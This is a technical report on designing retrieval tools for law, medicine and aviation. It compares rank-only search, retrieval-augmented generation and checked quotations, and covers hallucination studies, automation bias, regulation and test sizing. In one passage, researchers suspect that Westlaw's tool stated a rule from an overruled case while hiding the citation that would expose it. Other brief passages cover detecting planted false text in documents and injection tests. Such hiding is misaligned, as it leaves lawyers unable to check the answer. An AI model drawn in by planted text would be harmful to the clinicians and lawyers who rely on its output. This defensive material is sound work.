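| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

"Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without citations. Ask Practical Law AI had a fairly low hallucination rate mainly because it gave few complete answers, and almost half of those were hallucinated. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without documents, so RAG had reduced the problem.

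LexisNexis's promise was true only in that the links led to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. A rank-only system might also list that case, but it could not falsely attribute the opinion to Wilgarten.

The newest legal evaluation with detailed figures is by Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They tested eight combinations of a retriever and a model on 317 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Luxembourg's civil code. They then tested six of the combinations on 142 questions that a legal expert had written. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The last column gives the worse of the two systems that used Llama 3.1 8B, a small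 open model:

| Questions | GPT-4, keyword search | GPT-4, embeddings | GPT-5, keyword search | GPT-5, embeddings | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, GDPR | 30.9% | 20.1% | 20.1% | 36.2% | 48.3% |
| Benchmark, civil code | 15.5% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 22.0% | 45.8% |
| Expert, GDPR | 18.3% | 4.2% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 42.3% |
| Expert, civil code | 9.9% | 8.5% | 33.8% | 25.4% | 40.8% |

Both GPT models did much better than Llama, but GPT-5 was not consistently better than GPT-4, perhaps partly because it wrote more. With keyword search, GPT-5 made an average of 17.9 claims per answer on the GDPR benchmark, and only 1.5% of them were unsupported or contradicted. Even so, 20% of the answers contained at least one such claim, close to the roughly 24% expected if errors were independent. Half of those answers contained only one, which a reader could easily miss in such a long answer.

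Questions with a false assumption were often difficult. One example was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. Between 7% and 55% of answers to the expert's questions of this type contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the law.

Das and colleagues also report the share of answers that contradicted the evidence outright, but these figures are hard to interpret. For several systems, this share is higher than the share in the table, which should be impossible under the paper's definitions. The two measures may have used different reference texts. Lawyers did not review the labels, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model.

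Other results are more favourable to RAG. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 research questions typical of US private practice. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing where they came from. The AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy. Their overall scores, which also counted sources and presentation, were 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. But almost all participants struggled with questions involving several jurisdictions, where scores were 14 points lower on average.

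These figures can't show exactly how much the tools have improved since 2024. Magesh and colleagues deliberately included questions likely to cause trouble, while Vals AI used everyday questions and told the products which jurisdiction to search. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Even so, an AI product that outscores lawyers on ordinary research questions is a real advance, and a ranked list of cases would not have answered any of those questions.

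### Error rates in medicine

Kim and colleagues compared 800 answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without RAG. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers. RAG lowered the share of factual answers from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama.

The citations were also poor. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were relevant. Some references matched no retrieved passage, and the researchers tried to verify a sample of these. Their figures imply that about 1.5% of GPT-4o's references and 27% of Llama's may not exist. The stronger model had far fewer such references, and a simple lookup could have caught most of those that remained.

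When the retriever missed a necessary fact, the models were less likely to include it than when they received no documents. Llama included 46.7% of these facts without documents and 39.4% with them. Irrelevant passages apparently led the models to omit facts they would otherwise have included.

Kim and colleagues then improved the RAG system in two ways. The model reasoned about the question first, to produce a better search query, and a trained filter removed irrelevant passages. They tested both versions on five sets of medical questions and on published clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. These are the changes in accuracy compared with no RAG, in percentage points:

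| Model | Medical questions, basic RAG | Medical questions, improved RAG | JAMA cases, basic RAG | JAMA cases, improved RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

GPT-5.4, by far the newest of these models, did best with no documents. It probably knew most of what the passages contained, so they could do little but distract it. RAG can still be useful for strong models, because the tests covered established medical knowledge, and a hospital's own protocol or last month's guideline revision may not be in any model's training text. In those cases the model has to be given the document, and the user must be able to check it.

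It is also unclear which medical products are best. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that independent studies have reached opposite conclusions. One found that leading general models beat specialised clinical tools, but critics questioned the limited scope of its tests.

There is less evidence from aircraft maintenance. *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management* describes a RAG system for airworthiness directives, which are mandatory safety instructions from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The system runs offline on a small computer and answers in 4 to 10 seconds. Its average fidelity score was 0.83, which according to the paper means that most answers stayed grounded in the retrieved documents. That is not reliable enough for mandatory safety instructions unless users check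 the answers against the original directives.

### What a ranked list cannot do

RAG can combine documents. A technician may need to know which of three service bulletins apply to one aircraft and in what order to carry them out. A ranked list can show all three bulletins, but the technician has to compare them. RAG can also explain a rule in simpler words, answer a follow-up question and apply a table to a particular patient.

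Retrieval-augmented generation can also correct the user. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about a time limit in the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, in a question that relied on an outdated assumption. The answer explained the mistake and cited the current section. A rank-only system might have listed the same section, but a lawyer using it would have had to notice the conflict.

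These limits can affect safety if they drive users away. A doctor who has to read five guideline sections to find one number may turn to an unrestricted chatbot. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* notes that such chatbots are widely and freely available, and cites a survey in which 28% of employed US adults had used ChatGPT for work by March 2025, up from 8% two years earlier. A RAG system that searches approved documents would probably be safer than a general chatbot that doesn't. Developers of a rank-only system should therefore find out how often users leave without opening a document, and ask those users where they went.

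### Quotations that code can check

Developers can produce exact quotations in two ways. The model can return line numbers, and code then inserts the stored lines, as in the *SafeLLM* system for hospital guidelines. Or the model can copy out the words, and code rejects the quotation if it cannot find them in the cited document. The search should ignore only harmless differences, such as line breaks. Displaying the stored text is also safer than displaying the model's copy.

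A recent court case shows what such a check would catch. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit examined briefs that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product. The briefs cited real legal sources, but three of the quotations did not appear in those sources. The briefs also misstated two earlier decisions. According to the main brief, one of these decisions had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's leading role in a crime, but the court had upheld it.

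A text search would have found all three invented quotations in less than a second, but not the misstated decisions, because those were paraphrased. The main weakness of systems that mix exact quotations with model-written commentary is that a text search cannot check the commentary, and the quotations can make it look more reliable than it is.

An exact quotation can also mislead without any commentary. If a document contains the sentence "Do not give 500 mg to patients over 80", the fragment "give 500 mg to patients over 80" passes the text search. Code should therefore quote whole sentences at least, and preferably whole sections. Court opinions are a further problem because they often repeat each side's arguments. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's tool, it stated that a court had recognised players' full rights to what they created in an online game, but the court had only described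 an announcement by the game's owner. An exact quotation of that description could give the same false impression unless the user also saw who had made the announcement.

### Checking each claim

Another approach lets the model write freely and then checks what it wrote. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* breaks a medical answer into individual claims, so that each can be traced to a source and corrected if necessary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) highlights unsupported claims and omissions in summaries of witness testimony and leaves a person to evaluate the summary.

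*When fluency outpaces provenance* lists three questions about any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Code can answer the first with certainty. The second requires judgment, so an automatic check usually relies on another language model, which can also be wrong. If 20% of answers contain one bad claim and the checker catches 80% of them, 4% of answers still reach the user with an error. Every design, including a rank-only one, leaves the third question open.

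If a citation fails a check, the software should remove the claim along with the citation. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then suppressed the citation because the case was no longer good law. If so, the reader would still see the erroneous rule but not the citation that could have revealed the problem.

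### Templates filled with checked values

Some tasks need a new sentence every time, but the sentences differ only in a few values. The directions on a medicine label are a good example. A prescription might say "1 tab PO BID 7d", where PO means by mouth and BID means twice a day. The model extracts the values, and ordinary code puts them into a sentence that a person wrote:

```
Take [1] [tablet] [by mouth] [twice a day] for [7 days].
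```

Amazon Pharmacy described a system of this kind, called MEDIC, in 2024. It uses a small language model, trained on about 1,000 expert-labelled directions, to extract components such as the dose and frequency. Code then assembles the directions according to pharmacy rules and stops if something is missing or inconsistent. In a trial on the company's live service, MEDIC reduced near misses (errors in directions that staff catch before the medicine reaches the patient) by 33%.

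A template prevents the model from adding advice, but it doesn't guarantee that the values are right. If the model reads "twice a day" as "once a day", the label will be well written but wrong. People can't approve every label in advance, because five blanks with 20 permitted values each allow 3.2 million possible sentences. Code therefore has to check the values together as well as one by one. For example, it should reject "5 mL" for a medicine that comes only as tablets, and compare the total daily dose with the permitted maximum.

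### When search alone does better

*An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Lukens, Bishof and colleagues, 2025) compared search, RAG and a model alone on the same maintenance task. The task used a 1998 US Army truck manual that lists 224 faults, such as "Engine overheats". GPT-4.1 wrote 300 problem descriptions in a driver's words, each based on one fault. Each system suggested several possible faults for each description and scored a hit if the right one was among them.

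In the first test, the systems could suggest faults in their own words. The manual's list had no match for 94% of the suggestions from the model alone, and still none for 77% to 79% of those made with RAG. Many of these suggestions were possible causes, such as a worn valve, and some may have been sensible, but a driver could not look them up in the manual.

In the second test, the systems had to choose from the manual's list:

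| System | Right fault among the suggestions | Suggestions not on the list | Time for 100 descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 86.3% | 0% | 117 s |
| GPT-3.5 with the list | 69.6% | 0.14% | 301 s |
| GPT-3.5 with the list and RAG (three versions) | 57.3% to 64.3% | 0.54% to 1.41% | 323 to 334 s |

Search easily outperformed the model, and adding manual text made the model worse. Restricting the model to a closed list of faults nearly eliminated invented ones, as it does for medical codes, but the model still needed a validator to catch the rest.

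The study probably exaggerates the advantage of search. GPT-4.1 had access to the manual's text when it wrote the descriptions, so they often resembled the official wording. "Cab does not raise" is very close to the listed fault "Cab will not raise". GPT-3.5 was also already an old model in 2025. It sometimes did better when the wording differed, as when it matched a temperature gauge in the red zone with "Engine overheats". Lukens and colleagues did not test a rank-only design, in which the model reorders the search results. Jo's aircraft search system, which does this with newer models, improved on search alone. The study's results are still a good reason to measure search by itself before adding a language model.

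### Selecting passages by written reasons

*Ranking Free RAG*, by Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), proposes a different way to choose passages in sensitive fields. Their system, METEORA, works in five steps:

1. A language model reads only the question and writes several reasons that describe what useful evidence would contain.
2. For each reason, software selects the passage with the most similar embedding.
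3. Software also ranks all the passages by their similarity to the average of the reasons, and keeps those above the first unusually large drop in similarity.
4. It can add the passages immediately before and after each selected one, in case a rule continues across a break.
5. A second model call, the verifier, uses the reasons to discard passages that look false, contradictory or manipulative.

A language model then writes an answer from the remaining passages. METEORA is therefore a RAG system, and its answers can still misrepresent the passages or include claims that are not in them.

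Saxena and colleagues trained the model for step 1 on pairs of reasons, one that had led to the right passage and one that had led to a wrong passage. Across four collections of legal documents, one of financial reports and one of scientific papers, METEORA found an average of 93% of the relevant passages, compared with 82% for the best alternative that selected the same number of passages. Only 19% of the passages METEORA selected were relevant, so a person would find the selection tiring to read, though a model can skim it quickly.

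According to the paper, METEORA needs about 80% fewer passages than other methods to find the same share of the evidence. That average depends heavily on one collection of confidentiality agreements, where the alternatives needed 21 times as many passages. On the other five collections, a standard embedding search needed 1.7 times as many on average, so METEORA's saving was about 40%.

The verifier is useful but unreliable. The researchers planted false text in the documents for 30% of the questions, and the verifier's F1 score for detecting it was between 0.33 and 0.51. A simpler check, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, scored at most 0.15.

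A rank-only system could adopt the first three steps and show the selected passages directly. The number of results would then vary with the question instead of being fixed at five. The reasons would be useful in a log, because they affect the selection and so help a reviewer understand an odd result, but the user should not see them, because the model writes them. In a small test with 100 examples, four people who followed the verifier's instructions correctly identified planted or otherwise faulty passages 86% of the time.

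### Choosing a design for each task

The right design depends on whether the user needs a document, a value or an explanation. A hospital or airline can use several designs side by side, as long as the screen clearly separates approved text from model-written text.

| Task | Suitable design | Errors that remain | Who must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a maintenance procedure | Rank-only list of whole tasks | Wrong or missing task, or a task for another aircraft | The technician, in the certified manual |
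| Choose a fault code | Search alone, or a rank-only design if it tests better | A real code for a different fault | The technician, by following the troubleshooting steps |
| Choose a medical code | Rank-only choice, with the option to abstain | A real code that does not fit the patient | A trained coder, against the patient's record |
| Look up a dose or torque | Exact quotation, shown within its whole section | Wrong line, or an exception in another section | The doctor or technician who will use the value |
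| Write directions for a medicine | Template filled with checked values | A permitted value that differs from the prescription | A pharmacist, against the prescription |
| Find relevant court cases | Rank-only list, with each case's current status from a legal database | Missed cases, or cases without authority in this court | A lawyer, by reading the cases |
| Answer a legal or medical question from several sources | RAG with exact quotations and a check of each claim | Misread sources, omissions and unsupported claims | A lawyer or clinician, by opening every source the answer relies on |
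| Explain a subject to a trainee | RAG | Errors in the explanation | An instructor, before the trainee applies it to real work |

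## Human review and regulatory requirements

A rank-only system leaves the final decision to a person. A technician or doctor can skip a wrong first result or notice that nothing on the list fits. The harm from selection errors depends largely on how often people catch them, which also interests regulators.

### Trust in the first result

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. With a ranked list, the bias can lead a technician to follow the first task even though it is the wrong one, or to stop searching when the right task is not on the list.

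People favour the top of a list even in ordinary web searches. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* describes an eye-tracking study in which users usually looked at the top two results and were much more likely to click the first than any other. *Misplaced trust? (2021)* cites laboratory experiments in which people chose top results even when results further down were more relevant or more credible.

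Users respond to a document's relevance as well as its position. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems (2018)* analysed recommendations that the library Sowiport had displayed in random order. The top positions got more clicks, but a position also got 29% more clicks than usual, on average, when it held the most relevant document. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results (2023)*, people clicked accurate results more often when those results were higher on the page, but did not rate them as more trustworthy. Position may therefore influence what people open more than what they believe.

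### Clinicians who saw wrong advice

Experiments in medicine show how people react when the first suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

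| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures show that experience only partly protects radiologists from such mistakes. They cannot be used to estimate how often radiologists make these mistakes at work, because the AI product was imaginary and its error rate was high. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate than normal when the AI was wrong. It adds that people defer to a computer more when its output is harder to check.

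The experiment closest to a rank-only design is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. Some radiologists had no help, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats:

| Format of the advice | First or only diagnosis correct | Radiologists who followed it when it was wrong | Change in radiologists' accuracy (points) |
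|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 25% to 31% | +5.0 |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 63% to 80% | +2.5 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Only the last improvement in accuracy was statistically significant.

The radiologists followed a wrong first answer at least twice as often when it headed a list as when it stood alone, although one might expect the alternatives in a list to make people more critical. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down.

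The comparison is limited because each format was wrong on only four to seven cases, and not always the same ones. The list also included short justifications by GPT-4, which a rank-only system would not display. Even so, a developer should not assume that showing five results instead of one will make users more careful.

Rank-only designs hide the model's reasoning from users, so they lose the benefit of showing it step by step. Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. However, it had no significant effect when they analyzed only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

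Other trials are more encouraging. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with GPT-5's help and 37.2% without it. Its advice rarely led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the clinicians failed to use much of its correct advice.

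Training people about AI is not enough to prevent automation bias. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for one group, whose reasoning scores were significantly lower.

A rough calculation shows how much the user's behaviour matters. Suppose the wrong task comes first in 200 of 1,000 searches, about the rate in Jo's aircraft benchmark. If technicians follow a wrong first result 63% of the time, they will start 126 wrong tasks. If a better screen reduces this to 25%, they will start 50. To get the same result by improving the ranking alone, the developer would have to cut wrong first results from 200 to 79. Technicians may behave quite differently from radiologists, but developers can measure the rate with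 their own users.

### Interface choices

The hospital's pump search might display its results like this:

```
Search: pump alarms for air in line          Pump model: P2
3 of 214 approved tasks. The right one may not be here.

Task                          Use when
Clean the air sensor          Alarm sounds, no air in tubing
Flush air from the tubing     Alarm sounds, air in tubing
Test the air sensor           After replacing the sensor

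[ Open selected task ]        [ None of these fits ]
```

The technician can use the "Use when" column to choose between the first two tasks by looking at the tubing, without relying on their order. If the manuals have no such field, an engineer can write one for the tasks that people most often confuse and have it approved like any other text.

The line above the table is there because a short list can look complete when it is not. For the same reason, the screen should not label the top result "best match" or preselect it.

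The software should make technicians open the official document before they can record a task as found, because a link they may ignore is a weak safeguard. *Human Trust in AI Search (2025)* tested whether people trusted an AI answer less when some of its references were invalid. It found that participants spent more time and clicked more on answers with references, but it found no evidence that they noticed the invalid ones.

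A technician can open a document without checking it, so the software can also prompt for a fact that the technician has to read from the equipment, such as the pump's part number. Code then compares this with the part numbers that the task covers. Technicians who have to do this for every search will soon do it without thinking, so it is better to prompt them only when the collection contains a near-identical task for another part.

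The "None of these fits" button should be as easy to reach as the first result. It should lead to the same options technicians get when the system abstains, without requiring them to explain the rejection. Developers can test the button by removing the right task from the results of some searches. If technicians rarely press it in those searches, they are probably accepting whatever comes first.

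Warnings about accuracy can help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw neither (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

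A rank-only system could display a fixed sentence such as "In tests, the first task was right in 79 of 100 searches". It could also display a traffic light, since software can convert a model's rating to one of three colours without showing any of the model's text. But a green light beside a wrong task could do more harm than no light, and agreement between rankings predicted errors in single queries poorly. Before adding the light, the developer should therefore check how often it would be green when the first result is wrong.

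Some designers may want users to write down their own answer before they see the list. This would stop users from copying the first result, but it could make the list less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when shown before the doctors had formed an opinion, but had little effect when shown afterwards.

### What aviation rules require

It is tempting to justify rank-only designs by saying that aviation rules prohibit model-written content. The main US rule on how to carry out maintenance, 14 CFR 43.13, contains no such ban. The current text, in the eCFR's *Performance rules (general)*, requires anyone who maintains an aircraft to use the methods in one of these:

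- the "current manufacturer's maintenance manual"
- the manufacturer's Instructions for Continued Airworthiness
- "other methods, techniques, and practices acceptable to the Administrator", who is the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)

The rule governs how people do the work, not how they find the instructions, and it does not mention computer-written summaries. A technician who reads a summary and then follows the manual complies with the rule.

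Section 43.13(a) makes it risky to work from a summary alone. In the Cessna test by Ha and colleagues, GPT-4.1 left out the step of turning off the master switch. A technician who followed that procedure would not have used the manual's method, and could have found this out only by opening the manual. Model-written text can therefore help with a search but can't replace the source. An airline may ban model-written text, and other rules or contracts may restrict it, but developers should not cite 43.13(a) as a ban.

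A ranked list does not guarantee compliance either. Paragraph (b) of the rule requires the work to leave the aircraft in a condition at least equal to its original or properly altered condition. A technician who follows the removal procedure for the wrong valve may fail to meet that standard.

The rule also affects which documents belong in the approved collection. Under paragraph (c), the methods in an airline's own maintenance manual are acceptable unless the FAA has notified the airline otherwise. The FAA's *AC 120-77A* describes this as a way for commercial operators to meet paragraphs (a) and (b). If an airline has changed a task in its manual, a system that searches only the manufacturer's manual will display genuine text that is no longer the airline's procedure.

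Point 145.A.45 of Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014 requires European maintenance organisations to hold and use applicable, current maintenance data. When an organisation prepares work cards for its technicians, it must either transcribe the data accurately or refer precisely to the task in the manual. A rank-only system suits the second option well because its output is already a reference to a task. If a model rewrote the steps on a work card, its text would have to meet the standard of accurate transcription, and someone would have to check that it did.

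The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also preparing rules for AI itself. Its proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the proposal leaves room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 applying the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In a summary for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) described its approach as human-centred and risk-based. The summary still listed NPA 2025-07 and a proposed third issue of EASA's AI concept paper, so developers can treat both as guides to future requirements.

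### When a ranked list is a medical device

In the United States, a ranked list of approved treatments can itself be a medical device, even if every word on the screen comes from an approved source. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026, explains which software falls outside this regulation. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria it interprets are part of a federal law. To escape regulation as a device, the software must meet all of them:

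1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

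These criteria matter once a hospital uses the pump repair search's design to rank treatments or tests for a patient. They are not aimed at the repair search itself, which does not concern a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The FDA accepts lists, including prioritized ones, under criterion 3. Software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not meet this criterion. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. This exception does not cover a system that displays only its top choice when several treatments would be reasonable.

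The FDA used to distinguish more sharply between software that gives one answer and software that gives several. Its 2022 guidance classed software with a single, specific output as a device, but the 2026 version omits this wording, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA's reasoning in 2022, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, was that a single output may cause more automation bias than a list. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues suggests the opposite, though it was small and came out after the guidance changed.

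Criterion 4 is the hardest for a language model that ranks. The FDA's examples show what it demands:

| Software | Device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks approved cancer drugs for a patient, and shows the studies used and the basis for the order | No | The doctor can review the basis |
| Ranks authorized depression treatments for a patient, but does not provide the full studies or identify the closest matches | Yes | The doctor cannot review the basis |
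| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram, but does not adequately disclose which information it used | Yes | The doctor cannot review the basis |
| Ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image | Yes | The software analyses an image |

The first two systems both use a patient's record and a database of studies to rank treatments that the FDA has already permitted. They are regulated differently because they differ in what the doctor can see about the ranking.

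A rank-only system can easily show the patient details it used, the approved documents and their dates. Explaining the order is harder because the model may have put one drug above another for reasons nobody can state with confidence, and displaying the model's own explanation would bring generated text back onto the screen. A developer could have code rank the treatments by stated rules, such as whether the patient meets each condition in the guideline, and use the language model only to find the relevant guideline sections. Alternatively, the developer could accept that the product is a device and seek FDA authorization where necessary. The FDA allows other methods of meeting criterion 4, but none of its examples involves a language model that ranks approved documents, so a developer should ask the agency before relying on another method.

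In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails criterion 4 because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A list that helps a doctor choose a drug during a cardiac arrest would therefore be a device, however well it showed its sources. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is also a device, because criterion 3 covers only health professionals. A ranked list that is unregulated in a doctor's office can therefore be regulated in a patient's app, although the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk software.

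### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace failures and monitor the system in use. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign this oversight to competent people and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

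None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. The 2027 date covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

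Under the EU AI Act, the purpose of a ranking matters more than who wrote the text. Annex III includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, so a tool that ranks cases for a court may be high-risk, while the same tool in a law firm is not listed. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, and a simple case search might qualify. Annex III also covers the filtering of job applications, where every document is genuine but the order can decide who gets an interview.

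Under the AI Act, medical software can be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. In aviation, the Act's requirements mostly take effect through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own specifications. An internal search for pump repair tasks is probably not high-risk, but its developer will need much of the same evidence to show that it works.

### What to log for each query

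An evidence file is the collection of records and test results that supports a claim that the system is safe enough to use. Its basic unit is the log of a single query. For the pump example, this could be:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:14:22Z",
  "query": "pump alarms for air in line, no air in tubing",
  "filter": {"pump_model": "P2"},
  "collection": "2026-11-01",
  "versions": {"retriever": "r7", "prompt": "p12", "model": "m3"},
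  "candidates": ["T118 rev 4", "T260 rev 1", "T121 rev 2",
                 "T305 rev 1", "T122 rev 2"],
  "raw_output": "[3, 1, 5, 2, 4]",
  "validator": "valid",
  "retries": 0,
  "fallback": false,
  "displayed": ["T121 rev 2", "T118 rev 4", "T122 rev 2",
                "T260 rev 1", "T305 rev 1"],
  "opened": ["T118 rev 4", "T121 rev 2"],
  "confirmed": "T121 rev 2"
}
```

The technician opened the flushing task, T118, then went back and chose the sensor-cleaning task, T121. If the technician had confirmed T118 instead, a reviewer could use the same record to find out why:

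- If T121 is not among the candidates, the retriever missed it or the filter removed it.
- If T121 is among the candidates but low in the model's output, the ranker made the error.
- If the displayed order does not match the model's output, the lookup code has a fault.
- If T121 was at the top and the technician chose T118 anyway, the screen may not have made the difference clear.

The log records document numbers and revisions instead of the full text, so the hospital must keep old revisions, or nobody can later check what the technician saw. The log should also record the exact model version, because a commercial provider may change the model without changing its name.

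A reviewer should check a random sample of searches against the completed repairs. A technician who confirms the wrong task usually believes it is the right one, so logs alone will not show every wrong choice. Checking only complaints and rejected lists would miss the errors that automation bias causes.

### Tests to repeat after a change

Different changes can break different parts of the system:

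| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Malformed outputs, Hit@k, near-identical titles, missing answers, and the shuffle and injection tests |
| New manual revision | Displayed text against the publisher's text, index lookup, applicability filter, retrieval recall |
| New retriever or embedding model | Retrieval recall, Hit@k, any abstention threshold |
| New screen layout | A user test that includes wrong first results and lists without the right task |

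After a manual is revised, and before anyone compares the scores, a technician should also review every test query whose answer has changed and look for new pairs of near-identical titles.

When comparing two versions of a ranker, developers should run both on the same queries and count the queries whose result changed. Suppose the old ranker puts the right task in the top five for 912 of 1,000 queries and the new one does so for 894. If each ranker had been tested on a different set of queries, this difference of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance. If both ran on the same queries, developers might find that 30 queries went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. If the two rankers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the new ranker is almost certainly worse on this kind of query.

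Participants in the user test should start from a symptom or a work order, rather than from the official title as in the study of Jo's system. The developer should record both how often they accept a wrong task and how quickly they find the right one.

### How many test queries

Some failures should almost never happen, such as displaying a task for the wrong aircraft. A test without any such failures does not prove that the rate is zero, but it does set an upper limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this chance is 5% or less, we can rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence:

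(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a limit of 1%, n is 299, so 300 trials without a failure support a rate just below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, n is 2,995, or about 3,000 in practice. If the test does produce failures, it has to be longer to support the same limit:

| Failures in the test | Trials needed for a limit of 1% | Trials needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
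| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The developer must choose the number of trials and permitted failures before starting. Adding trials after each failure until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% figure.

A good system can also fail a short test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Allowing up to two failures in 6,290 trials raises its chance of passing from 22% to 39%. A hospital that wants to demonstrate a failure rate below 0.1% therefore needs either a system with a far lower rate or a much larger test.

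These numbers apply only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 300 queries ten times does not produce 3,000 independent trials. Neither does having ten technicians each perform 300 searches, because one careless person can account for many of the errors. A test set of only near-identical titles is useful for finding faults, but its failure rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary searches fail.

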